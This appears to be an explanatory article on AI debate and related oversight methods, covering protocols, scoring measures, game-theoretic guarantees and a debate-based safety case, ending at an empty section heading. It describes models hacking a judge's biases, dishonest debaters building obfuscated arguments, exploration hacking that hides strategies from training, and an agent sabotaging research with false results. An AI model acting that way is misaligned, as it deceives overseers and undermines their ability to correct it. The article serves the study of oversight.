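# How AI debate and two-party oversight hold up when a participant is replaced

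## Debate, critique and amplification, and what replacing a participant means

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two systems argue against each other and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. Researchers classify it under scalable oversight, the problem of giving correct feedback to a system whose work the supervisor could not have done and may not be able to check. Two closely related methods are critique, in which a second system looks for faults in a first system's answer, and amplification, which breaks a hard question into easier ones.

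In all of these methods, how far anyone can trust the verdict depends on who fills each role. A developer might replace a participant for many reasons, such as a new model coming out, a cheaper judge saving money, or one participant improving so much in training that its opponent can no longer match it.

### Why a weaker judge needs help

Developers shape large language models (LLMs) partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model gives an answer, a rater scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rater may be a person (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or another model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). Inaccurate scores from either kind of rater make the training worse.

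Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. For harder ones, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize when it is done well. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person then has to decide whether it is real, and the objection may have a flaw of its own. Debate follows that chain of objections until it reaches something the person can judge.

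Suppose a program must accept any list of whole numbers and return the largest sum of any unbroken stretch containing at least one number. A model submits a program that tracks the best sum so far, starting from zero. For the list 2, −1, 3 it correctly returns 4. For −3, −1, −2 it returns 0, although the best available sum is −1. A judge who tries a few ordinary lists will pass the program. The judge could check the all-negative list in a minute, but thinking of it is hard, and a participant stronger than the judge can do that.

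Mistaken verdicts matter more when they are used to train a model than when they are used once. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a buggy program does more damage than rejecting a good one, because a wrong rejection only withholds a reward, while a wrong acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards. A model in training may also learn what kind of answer the judge wrongly favors. If the judge is impressed by long explanations, for example, the model will write more of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking".

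### The protocols

The 2018 proposal has five rules, here applied to the program.

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question: does the program do what the task demands?
2. Each states an answer. Alice says yes and Bob says no, though the rules also allow them to agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Bob says that the program returns 0 for −3, −1, −2. Alice replies that the lists always contain a positive number. Bob quotes the line of the task that allows any whole numbers.
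4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to favor whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

A judge following this exchange would probably have changed sides at each of the three statements. So the debate stops when a debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, and it should not stop just because the judge feels sure.

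The debaters also follow a single line of argument rather than list every consideration, and whoever abandons that line loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. If Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali, Alice may attack Bali (the traveler's passport will not arrive in time) but may not switch to Hawaii. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's statements. A short exchange can therefore stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments, provided that both sides choose their moves well.

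The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Its authors acknowledge that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, honesty should be the best strategy for two debaters who play optimally, and in an idealized model such play settles every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, far more than the judge could settle alone. After training, the system can give its answer at step 2 without a debate.

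The debaters must also be about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues address this with self-play, in which one model plays both sides.

Later experiments often change the second rule. In the standard debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters assign the two answers, so one debater has to defend the buggy program even if it has detected the bug. The same study introduces open debate, where one debater argues for the answer the model would have chosen itself and its opponent argues for the other.

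Proposer-critic debate starts with one participant's answer. The proposer writes the program and defends it, the critic reads it and says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the program is correct. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the two speak at the same time in each round and both can win, because a critic may truthfully agree with a good answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead sample the judge eight times and divide the reward according to the votes, so if six votes favor the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Under both schemes, a capable critic should bring up the list of negative numbers. If the proposer had started its record at the first number in the list, which removes the bug, a critic under the first scheme could truthfully agree and win, but a critic under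 the second would still score higher by persuading the judge that something is wrong. Plain critique, the shortest form of the protocol, has no rebuttals, so the judge decides after seeing the answer and one assessment of it.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. A single system, the consultant, argues for an answer, and in most versions the judge may question it. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, and they concede that it makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Here the system that wrote the program would explain the loop to the judge and show that 2, −1, 3 gives 4, and all-negative lists would come up only if the judge thought to ask about them. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for measuring what a critic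 adds, because the consultant is never assigned a wrong answer.

Under the original rules, a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this weakness in a sketch of a safety argument based on debate, and prefers a newer variant that addresses it, called prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks its case into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each one. For example, the prover might claim that the loop examines every stretch and that the starting value of zero never affects the result. A good estimator would give the first claim a high probability and the second a low one.

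In amplification, which Christiano and others also proposed in 2018, an overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to helpers, and builds the full answer from their replies. During training, the helpers are calls to the model being trained. For the program, the overseer might ask one helper what the record holds before the loop begins and another what the task requires for an all-negative list, and then notice that the replies are incompatible.

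### Judged debate and peer discussion

Separate research on "multi-agent debate" uses the word differently. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. If three of five models voted that the program was correct, it would pass. The aim is a more accurate answer from the group. This method does not require a weaker supervisor, and no participant is assigned to win an argument against another.

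The two methods therefore respond differently to a change of participants. Removing one model from a group of five leaves four votes, but removing the critic from a proposer-critic debate deprives the judge of the only independent check on the answer. Results from one method do not carry over to the other. Kenton and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which peer debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of model responses. That finding counts against the discussion method but does not settle whether a critic helps a judge. Researchers combine the two methods when they replace a single judge with a panel of judges who vote or deliberate. Carro and colleagues ran such panels with three to seven members, where the peer discussion takes place among the judges after the debaters have finished.

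### Changing the cast

A debater or proposer contributes the answer and the best case for it. A weak one may defend a correct answer badly and lose. If the opponent is weak, a strong one may win with a wrong answer because its false claims go unanswered.

The critic raises points the judge did not think of. A critic that misses a bug in the proposer's program and agrees with the proposer may do more harm than having no critic, because the judge then has two participants telling it the program is correct. A dishonest critic can get a correct program rejected by inventing an input on which it supposedly fails. Having the judge check the input or letting the proposer reply helps guard against this.

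The judge decides the other participants' rewards, so both debaters can learn to exploit any systematic error in its verdicts. In most training experiments, the judge is a frozen model, whose parameters stay the same while the others adapt to it. Adding judges helps less if their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

In amplification, a helper contributes one piece of the answer. Nobody is assigned to attack that piece, so a wrong reply ends up in the final answer unless the overseer notices it. Irving and colleagues suggest borrowing from debate by training the part of the system that asks the questions to expose inconsistencies in the replies.

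Researchers have made, or proposed, these changes:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Removing a participant | Elasky and colleagues drop the critic and leave the proposer to argue alone before the same judge. |
| Making one weaker | Kenton and colleagues (2026) switch off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and hold its reply under fifty words. |
| Making one stronger | Kenton and colleagues (2024) keep the judge and compare debaters ranging from the small Gemma7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. |
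| Making one dishonest | Kenton and colleagues (2026) instruct the proposer to give a wrong final answer. |
| Freezing one while the other trains | UK AISI suggests training Bob further against a fixed Alice, to test whether Alice had been avoiding her best strategies. |
| Using a copy of the partner | Irving and colleagues give both debaters the same weights. |
| Using another model family | Carro and colleagues place GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama judges before two Claude debaters. |
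| Adding a third | Elasky and colleagues add a second consultant, with no critic, to see whether extra advocacy can match a critic. |

These changes rarely happen one at a time. When Carro and colleagues replace the judge, the new one differs from the debaters in model family and in how far it lags behind them, so either difference could explain a change in accuracy.

### The measures

Suppose a judge examines 100 programs, 80 correct and 20 with bugs. It accepts 76 of the correct programs and 14 of the buggy ones. This gives 76 true positives (TP), 4 false negatives (FN), 14 false positives (FP) and 6 true negatives (TN).

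**Judge accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the truth, here (76 + 6)/100, or 82%. That is only two points higher than the 80% a judge would score by accepting everything. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the same judge's score without debaters.

**Macro-F1** is the average of the F1 scores for correct and buggy programs, so it gives the two classes equal weight. The F1 score for a class is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). For correct programs this is 152/170, or 0.89. For buggy programs, where a true positive is a buggy program that the judge rejects, it is 12/30, or 0.40. Macro-F1 is therefore about 0.65. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 for the correct class and 0 for the buggy class, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44. Elasky and colleagues chose this measure because consultancy pushes judges toward agreeing with the proposer, and accuracy would reward a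 judge for defaulting to one verdict.

The **Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In the example, this is (456 − 56)/√(90 × 80 × 20 × 10) = 400/1,200, or 0.33. The judge who accepts everything scores 0 by convention, because the formula would divide by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the measure because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories. Kenton and colleagues (2026) track it during training and treat a drop as the sign that a model is exploiting the judge.

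An **Elo rating**, familiar from chess, describes how often a debater wins. If Alice has rating a and Bob has rating b, the standard formula gives Alice's chance of winning as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) estimate ratings from matches between different models (cross-play), and give each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between the two measures how much it helps the model to defend the correct answer. A high rating by itself shows only that a debater persuades this particular judge, and another judge may rank the same debaters differently.

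The **share of the performance gap recovered** measures how far a method raises performance from a floor towards a ceiling, and is calculated as (method − floor)/(ceiling − floor). In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2026), a model trained with the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.63% (the floor), one trained with a critic as well reached 74.74%, and one trained on rewards from an automatic answer checker reached 77.30% (the ceiling). The critic recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points, or 45% of the gap. The same 2.11 points would be a tenth of a 21-point gap, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the raw accuracies.

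## What the theory guarantees when the opponent changes

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with the best available strategy can count on at least a certain average result against any opponent, including a replacement. Much of the theoretical work on debate is about when the honest debater has such a strategy and whether a model with limited computing power could carry it out.

### What an optimal strategy secures

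Suppose Bob is honest and argues that the program from the earlier example has a bug. He can give a short rebuttal of whatever Alice says, or he can trace the program line by line. Alice can make one bold false claim or many small ones. The table gives Bob's chance of winning before a particular judge, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | Alice makes one bold claim | Alice makes many small claims |
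|---|---|---|
| Bob gives a short rebuttal | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bob traces the program | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If Bob always gives the short rebuttal, Alice can notice and switch to small claims, which holds his chance of winning to 0.4, and if he always traces the program, she can hold it to 0.5 with the bold claim. He does better by choosing at random. If he gives the short rebuttal with probability p, he wins 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) of the time against the bold claim and 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) against the small ones. Both equal 0.65 at p = 0.375, and any other p makes one of them lower. So a mix of 37.5% rebuttals and 62.5% traces wins 65% of debates against either attack, and therefore against any combination of the two. Alice can hold Bob to the same 65% by splitting her attacks evenly. This 0.65 is called the value of the game, and the minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has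 one.

As long as Bob keeps to this mix, replacing Alice cannot take his chance of winning below 0.65. A nearly optimal strategy is nearly as safe. If he splits his own arguments evenly, he guarantees at least 0.6 against any opponent, which is 0.05 below the game's value. However, the optimal mix does not exploit weak opponents. Against an Alice who only makes bold claims, it still wins 65% of the time, while the short rebuttal would win 90%.

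A debater that trains only against bold claims will learn to give the short rebuttal every time. It wins 90% of its debates in training but only 40% against a new opponent that makes small claims. The training record contains no sign of this drop.

The theorem applies only if the two rewards add up to a constant. This holds in Kenton and colleagues (2026), who divide the reward according to the judge's votes, but not in the scheme of Elasky and colleagues, where proposer and critic can both win. The theorem also does not extend to games with three players.

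The guarantee also requires the new opponent to choose from the same list of attacks. Suppose a stronger model can make a false argument whose flaw Bob cannot find. Against this argument, the rebuttal wins 0.3 of the time and the trace 0.2. Bob's old mix now secures less than 0.24, and even his best strategy secures only 0.3. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a debate game with each side's possible strategies fixed in advance, for example as all language models of a given architecture and size. A larger model is outside that set, so swapping one in changes the game.

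A new judge changes the game too, because the numbers in the table depend on the judge. Suppose another judge is harder for Bob to convince, and his chances become 0.6 and 0.3 with the rebuttal, and 0.2 and 0.7 with the trace. His old mix guarantees him only a 0.35 chance of winning. The best mix for this judge, 62.5% rebuttals, guarantees him 0.45.

In that second game, Alice can secure 0.55 while defending a false answer. The minimax theorem guarantees her result just as it guaranteed Bob's, because it concerns winning, not truth. With this judge, a model that could choose its side would score higher by being dishonest. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how an ordinary scoring rule can also reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. One debater honestly says 98%, the other says 99.99%, and whoever put more probability on the actual outcome wins.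 The exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose rewarding debaters for the accuracy of their probabilities, with a score that heavily punishes confident mistakes. Under the logarithmic score, for instance, the honest debater averages −0.098 and the exaggerator −0.184.

Whether debate favors the truth therefore depends on whether its rules and judge give the honest side the higher value. The main theorems show that they do when the judge is idealized, under differing assumptions about how much the debaters can compute.

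### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The 2018 proposal's result about PSPACE assumes optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

In a standard construction, the judge checks only one step of a long computation. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 2^50 steps, about a quadrillion, ends in "yes". She writes down what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then writes down the memory at the midpoint of the half he picked, and they repeat the process. After fifty rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

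If Bob always picks a half with an error in it, no opponent can win with a wrong answer, and if Alice always states the true contents of memory, no opponent can beat her when she is right. Both guarantees still hold if the opponent is replaced. But to know which half contains the error, Bob may have to run the quadrillion steps himself, which the theorem assumes he can do.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that this judge has to read very little of the debate. If a circuit of s logic gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the transcript, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The paper also proves that a judge who inspects a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide every problem that debate can decide efficiently, and no others. Formally, these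 problems make up the class PSPACE/poly, in which the judge may also receive some fixed advice for each question length.

Cross-examination in theory raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe it in *Writeup* (2020), which reports experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using a word loosely and later claiming whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken when the opponent made the statement, that has not seen the rest of the debate. A dishonest opponent must then either settle all the details in advance or risk contradicting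 itself. Cross-examination works only on a copy of the same debater, since an answer from a different model would not show what the original had meant.

### Arguments that neither side can check

Barnes and Christiano continued these experiments with cross-examination and several other fixes. They found that a dishonest debater could still often construct an obfuscated argument, even when both sides knew its conclusion was false.

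Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Efficient tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far beyond any known practical method. Suppose the dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress toward factoring the number. Whichever claim the debate turns to next, the dishonest debater can split it in the same way.

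The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the primality test works. Nearly every step holds up in whichever argument the judge samples.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this case to defeat debate, because the judge might learn that proofs about primality tests are much easier to check than claims about factors. They worried more about the physics questions they had been studying, because they believed that for all of them they could build false arguments that looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. In a version they worked out in formal logic,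 each round doubles the number of steps while leaving exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, so checking one at random exposes the lie about once in a thousand tries.

Honest arguments in these debates were also long, and a mistake in any one of their many steps could overturn them. In some partly expanded honest arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from a small research team and its contractors, who did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. It does show that the problem arises in ordinary argument as well as in cryptography.

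Self-play keeps the debaters equally strong, but it does not prevent obfuscation, because building an obfuscated argument takes little computation and finding its flaw takes a lot. Replacing the honest debater with a better model helps only if the new model can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments small enough for the debaters to check, or robust enough to survive a few errors. In terms of complexity classes, this limits the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a quick, randomized check can verify.

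### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make the debater who answers, Alice, write out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, as in the basic protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024). The other debater, Bob, names a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier ones it relies on, and decides whether it follows.

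Alice can no longer hide a flaw in a part of the argument she left unwritten. Bob repeats the computation and compares it with hers, and the first difference is an error that the judge can confirm. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, or about twenty million operations for a million steps, up to a constant factor. The number of questions for a human does not grow with T. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge.

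The theorem sets no limit on the dishonest debater's computing power, so the honest debater would still win if a developer replaced that opponent with any stronger model. The theorem does not cover replacing the honest debater with a model that cannot do its share of the work. After training, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors would accept Alice's answer without human feedback unless Bob points out a flaw, so a wrong answer would be accepted if a developer replaced Bob with a model that misses the flaw.

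Human judgments vary, so the same researchers also treat each judgment as a random draw from what different people would say. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says that 75% of raters would find such a flaw in a certain study. If Bob stops the debate there, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with her figure. Otherwise, the computation continues with a random answer that has a 75% chance of being yes. Each debater supplies part of the random number, so neither can control the draw.

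This version needs a stability condition, because small errors in many judgments could add up. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing every human answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. They contrast the average of a set of yes-or-no answers with their parity, meaning whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of giving the wrong answer, the average moves by about one percentage point at most, but the parity comes out wrong 43% of the time, so a conclusion that depends on parity is hardly worth computing from human judgments.

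Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, and the majority result of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. The number of human ratings grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings when K is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the theorem is better read as a result about how the number of ratings grows than as an estimate of how many are needed.

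The protocol's bigger drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, explains that this may be impossible even when the model's own reasoning is short, because the version a human can follow may have far too many steps to write down. The debaters could then explore only part of it, one subclaim at a time, and obfuscated arguments would become possible again. The theorem also assumes that both models can predict human judgments accurately. It allows for random disagreement among raters, but not for questions on which people are systematically wrong.

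### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shorter exchange but no longer requires Bob to find the flawed subclaim. He only estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The July 2026 version runs as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward if a random draw at Bob's odds matches her answer.
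2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities settles which subclaims count as true, and an agreed rule, such as "all must be true", turns the result into a verdict on the larger claim. If this verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
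5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the last level a human judges one small claim, and the two settle the difference between that judgment and Bob's probability.

The hidden factor example shows why this helps. Suppose Alice claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range up to its square root into ten intervals and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from a primality test that she is wrong. He says exactly one of her ten claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his earlier statement that the number is not prime, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit.

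Each of Alice's claims now has a probability of 90%. If a human could judge an interval directly, Alice might bet that 90% was too low for one of the claims. Since she does not know where the factor is, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, averaging zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the right interval himself, with a one-in-ten chance at each level, or one in 100,000 over five levels.

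Bob can also give the same probabilities when Alice is honest and all ten of her claims are true. He claims that one is false but that he does not know which. This makes him completely wrong about the main claim but wrong by only 0.1 about each part, so Alice can win very little by exposing him. The protocol cannot distinguish these two situations, so it accepts only arguments that do not depend on every part being right.

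This requirement is called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs ten claims to all be true has a ρ of 10. A more stable argument is one that concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, when 60 out of 90 do. At least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority was in doubt, so ρ is 4. The stakes in the debate rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so that a dishonest Bob loses more when he is caught than he gained earlier.

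Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. First, if Alice can find a stable way to break up the problem and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can play honestly and earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions against a Bob of any size, where d is the number of levels. Second, for any particular Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, even if she obfuscates. This Bob needs a limited amount of computation relative to hers.

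The two results differ in what happens when a participant changes. An honest Alice can keep her strategy when Bob is replaced. Bob's strategy can be defined only after Alice is fixed, because the proof constructs it by repeatedly testing his probabilities against that Alice's ability to find errors in them. A new Alice may notice errors that the old one missed, and would need a new Bob. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. The researchers therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

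The proof also does not provide a usable way to find Bob. The procedure it uses to show that a suitable Bob exists consults the true answers at every step, and nobody has those answers in the cases where debate is needed. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training would find a comparable estimator.

The theory has other significant limitations. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small. Honest arguments that cannot be made stable lose, which may exclude much of mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. The theory guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, so Alice may still be wrong on some. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026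 version corrects this.

Finally, training has to come very close to equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, with the other conditions in place, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if neither player could improve its payoff by ε/ρ^(d+1) or more. For an error rate below 5%, with a ρ of 4 and five levels, the theorem requires that possible gain to be below 0.01/4,096, or about two millionths. A loss of 0.05 was tolerable in the matrix game, but a much smaller one here could mean the theorem no longer guarantees anything about Alice's accuracy.

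### An honest strategy for any opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes Bob's dependence on a particular Alice. Four of its authors also worked on the corrected version. Alice states which of her subclaims are true and which are false, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes among them. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her stated answer matches the human's judgment.

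Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is sound because 66 of 99 published papers support it. If fewer than half actually do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says 50 of the 99 support it, a single mistake could reverse the result, and he would have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. He can reject that argument as too sensitive without checking any of the papers.

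In general, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false claim from one level to the next, so over d levels he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing Alice in any one debate. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, about 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching her at least once. That is a lot of debates for one question, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion endpoints in the complete set of arguments, with 99 subclaims at each of five levels.

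Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, which means it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins against every Bob. Bob can use the same procedure against every Alice, even one far more capable than he is, because he needs to understand how her subclaims support her conclusion but doesn't need to know which of them are true. The result holds for each question, not just on average.

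The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so an honest argument that depends on every step still fails. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that accesses human judgment only by asking questions can handle this class with many fewer answers. In the example above, any method that was right 99% of the time would need about 1,000 answers, counting both the judge's questions and Bob's predictions of what a human would say. The proof assumes that human judgments on the final claims are correct, so it does not cover replacing the judge with a less accurate one.

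### What a safety case asks of training

A developer relying on these theorems would have to show that a real training run satisfied their assumptions. In the UK AISI sketch mentioned earlier, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through what that would involve for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacenter that the developers reset after each run, and it learns to be honest through debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think current techniques are good enough to make the argument convincing.

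The argument depends on four claims: training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium; at that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit; and the agent cannot cause serious harm if its error rate stays within that limit. The equilibrium is between whole models, so neither debater could raise its average reward across all debates by having different weights.

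If Bob is replaced, the equilibrium may no longer hold. An honest Alice could still win, but if the new Bob misses errors that the old one would have caught, she could now get a higher reward by being dishonest. This would also undermine the third claim, because the agent keeps training on debate results while in use, and training meant to preserve honesty would begin to reward dishonesty. The protocol of Li and colleagues would work with any Bob who follows the prescribed procedure, but the developer would have to verify that the new Bob follows it.

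Replacing Alice invalidates more of the evidence. In prover-estimator debate, the old Bob may no longer be a good response to the new Alice, and the developer must again rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it would prefer humans not to know about. Training could then appear to settle at an equilibrium even though better strategies remained untried.

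Buhl and colleagues do not know of a reliable way to rule this out. They suggest, among other things, the earlier test in which Bob trains further against a fixed Alice. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. The same test would expose the debater in the matrix game who had learned only the short rebuttal, because a retrained opponent would switch to small claims and reduce that debater's win rate from 90% to 40%. But the test reveals only weaknesses that the retrained opponent finds. If both debaters are copies of one model and avoid the same strategies, Alice's reward might not fall at all. And if Alice passes the test but is later replaced, her result is no evidence about the new debater.

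Replacing the judge most directly affects the bound on errors. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judgment decides most debates, so the developer has to show both that people judge the final claims well and that the model imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training but worry about systematic ones. The judge also determines the rewards, so the old equilibrium may not hold under the new judge. The debaters would then need retraining, even if the new judge were more accurate.

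The claim about harm depends on the error rate and on how many bad actions would sabotage the research. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes one bad action on average. If a weaker Bob lets the rate rise to 1%, the agent makes ten. If five were enough for sabotage, that increase would take the average from below the threshold to above it, and a more capable agent in Alice's place might need fewer than five.

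## Removing the critic or the opposing debater

A developer might drop the second debater to save money, or because no available model makes a good critic. That leaves a consultancy, where nobody with comparable knowledge checks the answer. Researchers have measured the effect by giving the same judge both versions. Some found that the opponent helped the judge a great deal, and others that it did harm. The results depend heavily on whether the judge could see the evidence and on how the consultant got its answer.

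### Early comparisons

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison with people in every role. Judges answered two-choice questions about science fiction stories that they had not read and could see only through short quotations. In debate, two people who had read the story defended opposite answers. In consultancy, one reader defended an answer chosen at random and had twice the space per turn, so the judge received as much text per round as in debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

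The mistakes also had different causes. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation that a better debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a better consultant would obscure it more effectively. Michael and colleagues therefore expect the gap between the two methods to widen as debaters improve. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, they found no difference, possibly because it was not yet skilled enough at deception or debate. They also added consultancy partway through data collection, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched.

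Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it did less well against a judge answering alone. On tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a judge that lacked the article but not one that could read it. On most of the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had a small advantage or none. Much of the early success of debate may therefore have come from passing hidden text to the judge, which does not help a judge that has the text but cannot follow the reasoning.

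### Assigned and chosen answers

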